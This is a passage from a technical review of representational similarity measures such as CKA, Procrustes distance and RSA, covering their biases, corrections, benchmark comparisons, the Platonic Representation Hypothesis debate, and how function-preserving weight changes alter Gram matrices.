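As an example of this second case, suppose two layers share one direction that holds half of each layer's variance, and each layer spreads the rest evenly over 100 directions that the other lacks. Then r = 200, e = 0.07 and p = 1, while CKA is 0.99. CKA is so high because, as with the easy and hard properties, it squares the variances, which gives the shared direction 10,000 times the weight of each private one. Procrustes distance doesn't square the variances, so it reflects the unmatched half of each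 layer.

Harvey and colleagues link the result to earlier experiments in which high Procrustes similarity came with high CKA. Procrustes distance is therefore safer if many weak directions might matter, but if those directions contain mostly noise, a large distance may reflect nothing useful.

### Layers as points on a path

The same measures can compare the layers of one network. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok et al., 2022) divides each centred Gram matrix by its length, √(sum of squared entries). Each layer is then a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the distance along the surface between two layers is the arccosine of their CKA. The raw pixels and the correct labels also have Gram matrices, so they are points on the sphere too, and the layers form a path that starts at the pixels.

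They computed such paths from 1,000 test images for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, mainly residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The path of a 14-layer network turned by nearly 90 degrees at almost every block, and only the later blocks moved noticeably towards the labels. Across networks, a block that moved 0.1 radians towards the labels typically also moved about 0.3 radians sideways, so its step pointed about 72 degrees away from the labels.

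Before training, the layers moved away from the pixels without getting closer to the labels. Progress towards the labels appeared within the first few dozen training steps, but training did not straighten the path, and the turns became closer to 90 degrees. Random high-dimensional directions tend to be nearly perpendicular, but that doesn't explain this change.

Lange and colleagues plotted progress against relative depth and found that residual networks of different depths followed similar paths, with smaller steps per layer in deeper networks. In VGG networks, which lack shortcut connections, progress depended more on the absolute number of layers. At a given depth, wider residual networks moved less sideways.

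The detours don't prove that the networks compute inefficiently. Lange and colleagues suggest that distance on the sphere may be a poor guide to how hard a transformation is to compute. A single block also has too few parameters to move its Gram matrix in every direction, so the direct route may not be available. Other distances, including a version of Procrustes distance, also showed long detours and sharp turns, so the pattern isn't specific to CKA.

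### Which measures recover known groupings

Researchers have tested the measures on networks whose similarities and differences they know. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether differences in representations correlate with differences in accuracy or in individual outputs, among networks that differ only in random seed. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether a measure gives lower similarity to layers further apart in a network.

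The table gives some results for the language model BERT on movie reviews and the image network ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Scores for output differences and layer order are rank correlations. Scores for random labels are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

| Measure | Outputs: BERT | Outputs: ResNet18 | Random labels: BERT | Random labels: ResNet18 | Layer order: BERT | Layer order: ResNet18 |
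|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Norm of the matrix difference | 0.24 | −0.41 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.33 |

No measure was best in every domain. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, did best for vision. Even the strongest correlations in the table between similarity scores and output differences are modest, so a similarity score only weakly predicts whether two networks give the same answers.

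The random-label results for BERT suggest that the overall size of the features can matter. The unnormalised matrix difference scored 0.91, far above CKA, and Procrustes distance rose from 0.49 to 0.86 when Klabunde and colleagues kept the original scale of the features instead of setting it to 1. Normalisation apparently removed a difference between networks that had learned true labels and networks that had memorised random ones. But on the output test for ResNet18, the unnormalised difference scored worse than an uninformative measure would.

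All of these tests except the layer-order test use only the last hidden layer, and the group tests assume that networks trained in the same way have similar representations. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, rescale a centred Gram matrix and add 1/n to each entry, so that no entry is negative and every row sums to 1. Each entry can then serve as the probability of stepping from one input to another in a random walk. Taking t steps corresponds to raising the matrix to the power t, which raises each eigenvalue of the rescaled centred matrix to the same power and gives the leading directions even more weight. A second variant multiplies the matrices of several layers together, so that one score compares whole networks. The new measures achieved the best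 results yet on the ReSi accuracy and output tests for language and vision.

A different test asks whether similarity scores reveal how a network was built. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet images, and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. They measured separation by d′, the gap between the average similarity within and across families, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

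| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 2.09 |
| CCA, two variants | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Among the methods that map one layer onto another, those that allowed more flexible mappings separated the network families less well. This fits the decoding interpretation, since different families may make much the same information available to a linear decoder but give it different amounts of variance, which affects CKA but has little effect on CCA. RSA separated the families best here but did not stand out in ReSi, where most groups contain networks of one architecture trained on different data, so a measure that identifies architectures well may not be good at detecting what a network has learned.

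Wu and colleagues also combined all the measures into one network of similarities, which raised d′ to 12.42. Simply averaging the measures did not produce a similar improvement. Part of the increase may come from sharpening existing clusters, because the combined score strengthens links between models that share neighbours. The combined score also no longer shows which property two models share.

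The choice of inputs can matter more than any of these refinements. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used vowels, whose acoustic arrangement phoneticians can measure without a neural network. They compared this arrangement with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90, simple spectral features 0.85, and untrained networks 0.50. CKA and Procrustes distance also put the pre-trained models ahead of the spectral features, by a similar margin relative to each measure's scale.

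Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, although the gap to be measured was only 0.0545. Varying the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the gap by 0.005. These choices affected the rankings of languages but not those of models.

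## Errors from limited inputs, units and trials

Changing the vowels changed Khaous and Wisniewski's scores because a Gram matrix covers only the inputs in its probe set. A researcher who compares two vision models on 1,000 photographs usually wants to know how similar they are on photographs in general, so the score is an estimate. In brain recordings the units are also a sample, because electrodes reach only a small fraction of a region's neurons. The same neuron also responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Averaging over repeated experiments cancels the random part of the resulting error but leaves the bias.

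### Inputs paired with themselves

For M inputs and two layers with centred Gram matrices K̃ and L̃, the numerator of CKA is the sum of all K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ. After scaling, this sum estimates an average over pairs of independently chosen inputs. But M of its M² terms pair an input with itself. These terms are products of squared lengths, so they are never negative and raise the sum even if the layers have nothing in common.

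Random numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose each layer has N units and every activation is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are then about N, and the other entries are random, with mean zero and typical size √N. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the diagonal ones add up to about MN². The squared entries of each matrix add up to about MN² + M²N. CKA is therefore about

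MN²/(MN² + M²N) = 1/(1 + M/N).

| Units per layer | CKA of two unrelated layers on 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same problem in real recordings. They compared two image networks with fMRI (brain scans) and MEG (magnetic recordings) of people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong picture. Plain CKA increased over the networks' layers for both the real and the shuffled data. The shuffled data scored as high as the real data for MEG and only slightly lower for fMRI. Without this control, the scores would have looked like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

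Two layers have a higher CKA by chance when they spread their variance over more directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that randomly shuffling one layer's inputs gives an average CKA of √(PR_K · PR_L)/(M − 1), where M is the number of inputs and PR_K and PR_L are the participation ratios (effective dimensions) of the two centred Gram matrices.

### Removing the diagonal terms

The standard correction, which Song and colleagues published in 2012, averages only over distinct inputs. Setting the diagonals to zero after centring is not enough, because every centred entry contains averages over all the inputs. The correction therefore starts from the uncentred matrices, sets their diagonals to zero to give K⁰ and L⁰, and does the centring with separate terms:

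S(K, L) = [ΣK⁰ᵢⱼL⁰ᵢⱼ − 2Σrᵢsᵢ/(M − 2) + (Σrᵢ)(Σsᵢ)/((M − 1)(M − 2))] / (M(M − 3)),

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the sums of row i in K⁰ and L⁰. Debiased CKA is S(K, L)/√(S(K, K)·S(L, L)). It can be slightly negative. When the inputs of one layer are shuffled, it averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4/M, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. In the experiment by Murphy and colleagues, it was zero for shuffled data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data and zero for the real MEG data.

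This correction is usually sufficient for artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit. Brain recordings need another one.

### Units paired with themselves

Each entry of K is a sum over units, so its square is a sum over pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. These self-pairs inflate ΣKᵢⱼ², which is in the denominator of CKA. The numerator has no self-pairs because it multiplies units of one system by units of another. Recording few units therefore lowers CKA, while using few inputs can raise it.

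Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculated the size of this effect. If each neuron's variance is normalised, debiased CKA is on average about the true value multiplied by

1/√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/N₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/N₂)),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. For two identical populations with a participation ratio of 100, recording 50 neurons from each gives a score of 0.34 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 from each gives 0.91. Tests on unrelated random matrices cannot reveal this error, because the true value there is zero and remains zero after multiplication.

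The remedy is to average over pairs of different units in the denominator. This can't be done from K alone, because the self-pair terms depend on the unit axes.

Chun and colleagues tested the correction on recordings from two macaques that had seen 20,000 photographs. Each animal had about 1,000 electrodes across three visual areas: V1 (the earliest), then V4 and IT. When they split one area's electrodes into two groups, the true CKA between the groups was 1 on average. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the older estimates were much lower. Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

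These values also affect how to interpret comparisons between brains and models. Late network layers match IT less well than early layers match V1, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the networks are poor models of IT, because the two monkeys also resemble each other less in IT. Relative to the similarity between the monkeys, the networks matched all three areas about equally well.

### What few neurons do to the spectrum

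*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) traces the error from recording too few neurons to individual eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. It treats the recorded neurons as a random projection of the whole population and calculates how much each eigenvector of the measured matrix overlaps with its counterpart in the full one. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are preserved, but those with small eigenvalues mix with one another until they have almost no overlap with the true ones. Recording more neurons recovers more eigenvectors, while showing more inputs makes little difference to the leading ones.

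This mixing can reverse a ranking of models. A simulation with 200 inputs and 30 neurons used a version of CCA that compares the ten leading eigenvectors and ignores their eigenvalues. One model matched the "brain" mainly on its first three eigenvectors and another on the next three. The second model was truly more similar, but the first scored higher. For CKA, the correction factor from Chun and colleagues suggests that rankings are more reliable on average, because the factor is the same for all fully recorded models compared with the same brain data.

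Kang and colleagues also tried to recover the lost similarity. They assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, fit its exponent to the measured eigenvalues, and infer the eigenvector overlaps most likely to have produced the data. In simulations where the true similarity was 1, the method's estimate was close to 1 with about 20 neurons. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons from visual area V2, the method gave a higher similarity than the raw score for every model. An increase is expected, but the true values for V2 are unknown, and the result depends on the power-law assumption.

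### Noisy responses and repeated trials

Noise creates a similar problem if it is correlated across neurons, for example because an animal's alertness changes from moment to moment. Two neurons recorded on the same trial then share a fluctuation, and the product of their responses includes it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that this bias can make two systems look either more or less similar. Recording more neurons or showing more pictures does not remove the bias, and averaging over L trials per picture shrinks it only as 1/L.

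Two trials per picture are enough to remove the bias from the squared kernel distance. For each pair of neurons, the estimator takes one neuron's responses from the first trial and the other's from the second, so that no product contains noise the two neurons shared within a trial. If the noise is independent across neurons, one trial is enough, because the estimator already leaves out each neuron's product with itself. Many large datasets have only one trial per picture, so their users must assume that noise correlations between neurons are small.

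### An unbiased distance

Xiong and colleagues combine the corrections for inputs and units into an unbiased estimator of the squared centred kernel distance, ‖K̃ − L̃‖², with each matrix scaled by its numbers of inputs and units. They also prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Suppose every unit in one system responds to inputs according to the same curve, a cosine wave. In the second system, each unit follows that curve with probability p and otherwise follows a perpendicular one, a cosine of twice the frequency. The true CKA is then

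p/√(2p² − 2p + 1).

An experimenter who records N units from the second system learns about p only from how many of them follow the first curve. That number has a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p. CKA is not a polynomial in p, so no estimator of it can be unbiased for every p. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which is 2 − 2√p here. The squared kernel distance is 2(1 − p)², a polynomial of degree two, so two units are enough to estimate it without bias.

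An unbiased estimate may still be far off in any one experiment. Let ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, and let Δ² be the true squared distance. The variance of the estimate is at most

C(Δ²ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the units' responses can get. If Δ is zero, only the ε² term remains, so similar systems need less data for the same precision.

The error in an estimated kernel distance falls with the number of images, M, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. The distance is an average over pairs of inputs, so estimating it does not require the response to each one. Estimating even one neuron's response to every possible image, by contrast, gets much harder as the dimension grows. Under a standard smoothness assumption, the error of that estimate falls as M^(−2/(2 + D)) for D dimensions, so with 98 dimensions, halving it would take 2⁵⁰ times as many images.

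The bound also suggests how to divide experimental effort between images and neurons. With 100 images and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.03. Increasing the number of images to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.0201, whereas using 1,000 images and 1,000 neurons per system lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons roughly equal, allowing for the cost of each.

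The bound was tested in three settings. In random one-layer networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, the variance fell at least as fast as predicted. With large samples, it was even lower in high dimensions because the distance was smaller there. In convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the variance scaled similarly for ImageNet test images and pictures from a macaque experiment. Comparisons between the two macaques also followed the predicted pattern, with similar variance in V1, V4 and IT. CKA's variance was much less regular in the same tests.

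The constant C is too loose to give error bars, so Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the variance by resampling both inputs and units. They do not claim that the kernel distance is the best measure of similarity, and they note that its sensitivity to scale may be undesirable.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance levels are central to a dispute about whether large models are becoming alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, their Gram matrices should become more alike as the models grow.

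To test this, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many picture–caption pairs appeared in both lists. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers. More capable language models had higher overlap with the vision models.

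*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that model size alone can raise such scores in two ways. First, wider layers have a higher chance level of CKA. In this dataset, the ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, and two layers of random numbers would have a CKA of 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score rises even if no layers match. Layer width is much less of a problem for nearest-neighbour overlap, whose chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

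Their reanalysis used 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same 1,024 pictures. To calibrate a score, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recorded the highest layer score for each shuffle. They set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of these highest scores and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

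| Measure | Correlation with language-model capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as weaker than the Platonic one, since identical distances would imply identical neighbours. They caution that models may still be converging globally, even though calibrated evidence for it is lacking.

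*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that calibration can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, while a larger model has a best score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.45. Calibration changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model appears less aligned. Something similar happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

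Two checks support this reply. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, and calibration hardly changed its trends. The trend in calibrated CKA also kept its sign in all four model families when the comparison used the middle or last layer instead of the best match. But two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) questions the evidence about neighbours, because it found that the overlap collapses on much larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays fixed. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this collapse to the size of the set, because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 16,384 pictures than among 256. From the smaller set to the larger, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap expected by chance fell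 faster, so the ratio of the two rose from about 2 to about 14. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing a local measure of which inputs are near each other with global measures of distance. The paper instead compares minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs using the shortest possible total length. The overlap between the models' trees generally grew with capability even after calibration, but the trend weakened when shared links also had to have similar lengths. The paper interprets this as convergence of global structure. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so most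 of the agreement was local.

The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the features. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models became more similar to vision models as size increased, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap after subtracting chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping.

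## Same function, different Gram matrices

Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU units that each copy one input coordinate, so that the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are their own feature vectors. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the increase, so the network gives the same output as before for every input. But the feature vectors are now (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The third was at distance 1 from both of the others and is now ten times farther from the second than from the first. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.80.

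A network's function therefore does not determine its Gram matrix K, as Cain's experiment with cancelled maps also showed. This does not settle how many Gram matrices are compatible with the same function, or whether training ever produces more than a few of them.

### Four types of solution in a linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) covers two-layer linear networks, which turn an input x into the feature vector W₁x and then into the output W₂W₁x. It considers every pair W₁, W₂ that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a training set, and distinguishes four types of solution. The size of a matrix here means the sum of its squared entries.

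| Solution type | Which weights qualify | Gram matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Any that reach the lowest training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Those with the smallest product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Those with the smallest total size of the activations and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Those with the smallest total size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

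General linear solutions can give different outputs for inputs unlike the training data. Least-squares solutions all have the same product W₂W₁, so they compute the same function everywhere, but their Gram matrices can be almost anything.

To see why, suppose that the n training inputs are linearly independent and that the hidden layer has at least n units. Let K be any invertible n × n matrix without negative eigenvalues, and choose any feature vectors whose Gram matrix is K. Because the inputs are independent, some W₁ maps each input to its chosen feature vector and sends directions absent from the training data to zero. Because K is invertible, some linear readout W₂ then fits the targets, whatever they are. The same function is therefore compatible with every invertible Gram matrix. Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that had learned a hierarchy of categories, choosing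 weights that arranged its items' feature vectors in the shape of an elephant.

The two minimum-norm types leave only the choice of axes free, which does not affect K. Let Y hold the targets, with one row per input. If the inputs are linearly independent, minimum representation-norm solutions have

K = (YYᵀ)^½,

which has the eigenvectors of YYᵀ and the square roots of its eigenvalues, like the matrix that training from tiny weights produces on whitened inputs. For minimum weight-norm solutions, let P hold the inputs as rows and let M be the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. Then

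K = P(MᵀM)^½Pᵀ,

which mixes the similarities of the inputs with those of the targets. With whitened inputs, the two types coincide.

These differences affect comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues moved the weights at random among solutions of each type. RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm solution and a minimum weight-norm solution did not match perfectly even for the same function. The accuracy of linear regression from one layer's activations to another's also depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

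### Noise in the weights and noise in the inputs

A network with a single hidden unit shows why one kind of robustness fixes K and another does not. The unit has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and the network must output 1 for the input 1. Any a and b with ab = 1 satisfy this, and the only entry of K is a².

First add independent noise ε₁ and ε₂, with mean 0 and variance σ², to the two weights. The error becomes

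(a + ε₁)(b + ε₂) − 1 = bε₁ + aε₂ + ε₁ε₂,

and its mean square is σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴. This is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives K = 1. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, as for the rescaled ReLU unit, the first term is about 50 times larger. A large activation magnifies noise in the outgoing weight, and a large outgoing weight magnifies noise in the incoming one.

Adding noise ξ to the input instead gives the output ab(1 + ξ) = 1 + ξ, whatever a is. Input noise passes through both weights, so its effect depends only on their product.

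Braun and colleagues prove both results for larger networks. Noise in the weights adds an expected loss proportional to the size of the activations plus the size of W₂, so the most robust networks are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions. This assumes particular noise levels in the two layers, but other levels only multiply the best K by a constant. The networks most robust to input noise are the least-squares solutions, which leave K almost arbitrary. Predictions for new inputs also depend only on W₂W₁, so two networks could do equally well on every test of their outputs, including error on new data, and still have unrelated Gram matrices.

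By this argument, fixed Gram matrices are more likely in brains, where synapses fluctuate, than in digital networks, where stored weights stay the same. But training can favour small weights for other reasons, since weight decay penalises large weights directly and small initial weights encourage feature learning. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures could explain why networks often converge on similar representations, although their analysis does not assume any particular training method.

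### Elephants in a digit classifier

To test whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the handwritten digits of MNIST, starting from small weights. The hidden units' activations for 1,024 training images can be displayed as a square picture, with one number per pixel. They then used constrained optimisation to adjust the weights until this picture showed two elephants, while requiring the network to give every image in the training set the same label as before.

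The constraint covered only the labels of training images, so the scores behind those labels and the network's behaviour on new images could still change. Braun and colleagues therefore also made changes that leave the function exactly the same. They rescaled units, as in the opening example, and duplicated units, halving the outgoing weights of both copies. They also added nuisance units, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These changes let them replace the Gram matrix with one that did not reflect the digit classes.

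They then added noise to the weights of eight trained networks and of the altered versions. Test error rose faster in the altered versions, consistent with the linear theory. Nuisance units, for example, have outgoing weights of zero, so they don't affect the output until noise changes those weights. Duplicated units increased the error less because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. When noise was added to the inputs instead, the altered versions performed almost the same as the originals.

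### Adding, copying and rescaling units

The Gram matrix is a sum with one term per unit. If vⱼ is the column of unit j's activations on the n inputs, then

K = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … .

Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 multiplies its term in the Gram matrix by 100. Duplicating a unit repeats its term, and adding a nuisance unit adds a new term of almost any kind. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the features only through these operations or their reverses. The paper does not claim that the class includes every such change.

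Extra units widen the range of possible Gram matrices. For instance, we could copy the hidden units of a second network into the first, give them outgoing weights of zero, and scale up their activations until they dominate K. The first network would still compute the same function, but its Gram matrix would be nearly proportional to the second network's.

Theiss and colleagues measured this freedom by the correlation between K's off-diagonal entries and those of a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings. As a ReLU layer gets wider, the same function can produce a wider range of correlations, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If each input has more coordinates than there are probes, as photographs usually do, the limit is generally the full range from −1 to 1. For 100 photographs, 4,949 units more than the minimum are enough to reach it.

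Training alone can also produce different Gram matrices. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six solutions in two families, and Gram matrices from different families were almost uncorrelated. Both families give the same outputs on the four training points but compute different functions between those points.

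Minimizing the sum of squared weights again removes much of the freedom. Nuisance units disappear because their incoming weights add to the sum without affecting the output. Each remaining unit balances its incoming and outgoing weights, which would undo the rescaling in the opening example. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which this leaves a single Gram matrix at every sufficient width, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the output. All six XOR solutions satisfy these conditions.

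### Four units on a ring

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found a case in which K varies although there are no spare or rescaled units. The inputs are points on a circle of radius 1, each given by its angle. Four ReLU units have preferred directions at φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. For φ between 0 and 90°, four evenly spaced inputs have these feature vectors:

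| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

Every feature vector has length 1, because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. Opposite inputs share no active unit, so their inner product is 0. Neighbouring inputs share one active unit, so their inner product is sin φ cos φ. At φ = 0, each input activates its own unit and K is the identity matrix. At φ = 45°, each input activates two units equally, so the inner product of neighbours is ½ and the angle between their feature vectors is 60°, down from 90° at φ = 0. The CKA between the layers at φ = 0 and φ = 45° is 0.82.

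A linear readout recovers the input exactly for every φ. Let w₁ and w₂ be unit vectors in the preferred directions of units 1 and 2. The readout multiplies each unit's preferred direction by its activation and adds the results. Units 1 and 3 have opposite preferred directions, so at most one of them is active, and together they contribute (w₁·x)w₁. Units 2 and 4 contribute (w₂·x)w₂. Because w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the two contributions add up to x.

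As the input goes around the circle, its feature vector traces a closed curve. Changing φ slides every input along this curve without changing the curve itself. The curve is not a perfect circle, so the straight-line distance between two inputs 90 degrees apart depends on where they lie on it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a shift does not affect the best achievable performance on a task if the inputs, the task and the measure of error are all symmetric under rotation. The shift can matter if, for example, upright images have a special meaning.

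Minimising the weights does not single out one of these networks. They all have the same total squared weight, because the incoming and outgoing weights of every unit have length 1 whatever φ is. The uniqueness result of Theiss and colleagues does not apply because opposite ReLUs combine into a purely linear output, which violates one of its conditions.

### Rings that networks learn

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input, using stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. Networks with four hidden units learned the evenly spaced arrangement. As training continued, φ kept drifting, and K drifted with it.

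More units would normally make the effect small. If each unit responds to half the circle and the number of units n is a multiple of four, the range of the normalised inner product is (2/n)·tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four units and 0.025 for sixteen. But training can prevent this reduction. In one experiment, noisy gradient descent turned fifteen units towards only four directions. In another, a penalty on the total activation left only four units active. The Gram matrix kept varying in both experiments.

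They also trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among the runs with fifteen active units, φ strongly affected the inner product of two images 25 degrees apart but had no clear effect on reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.03). CKA between two runs fell as the difference in φ grew (a correlation of −0.91). Someone who compared these networks by CKA could easily conclude that they had learned to do different things.

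The evidence for ordinary image models is weaker. In the pretrained models ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2, the Gram matrix of a rotating image changed with the starting angle. But these models were not trained to treat all rotations alike, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not claim that the different matrices serve the models' tasks equally well.

### Early work on manipulating CKA

Some of the first systematic warnings about function-preserving changes concerned CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of centred feature vectors, moved some of them a distance c in one direction, and calculated the CKA between the original and altered sets. If they moved a single vector x out of n, CKA approached

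(‖x‖² / average squared length) · √PR / (n − 1)

as c increased, where PR is the participation ratio. For 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 100 and a vector of typical length, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the vectors have not moved. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, the network's output does not change at all.

The result also applies to whole classes. If all the dog features were moved away from the lorry features, parallel to the boundary between the two classes, the same linear classifier would still separate them with the same margin, but CKA would usually fall. Davari and colleagues also optimised networks directly for a desired CKA while preserving their behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues note that this made it possible to give several layers chosen CKA scores with almost no effect on the network's function.

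Long outlying vectors also arise in training without deliberate manipulation, though the manipulation experiments cannot establish how often training has the same effect. Examples include the image classifiers in which a few images with plain backgrounds dominated the Gram matrix, and the first tokens in language models.

### What training finds unless prevented

Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, allow a direct comparison of the solutions that training finds with others that exist. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 such networks to add up one of two noisy signals, selected by a cue. The networks had different random seeds and four scales of initial weights, but all learned essentially the same solution. Each kept its running total as a position along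 a line of nearly stable states, with one line for each cue. Linear regression could predict any network's activity from any other's almost perfectly.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the first ones. These networks solved the task with oscillating activity instead of using the lines of stable states to store the total. On some tasks, such alternative solutions did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. The usual training method was therefore strongly biased toward some of the solutions the task allowed.

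Qian and Pehlevan penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the reference network's, rather than the CKA or RSA similarity between them. A network could drive either of those scores close to zero by keeping the reference solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with irrelevant activity.

### The case that hard tasks force alignment

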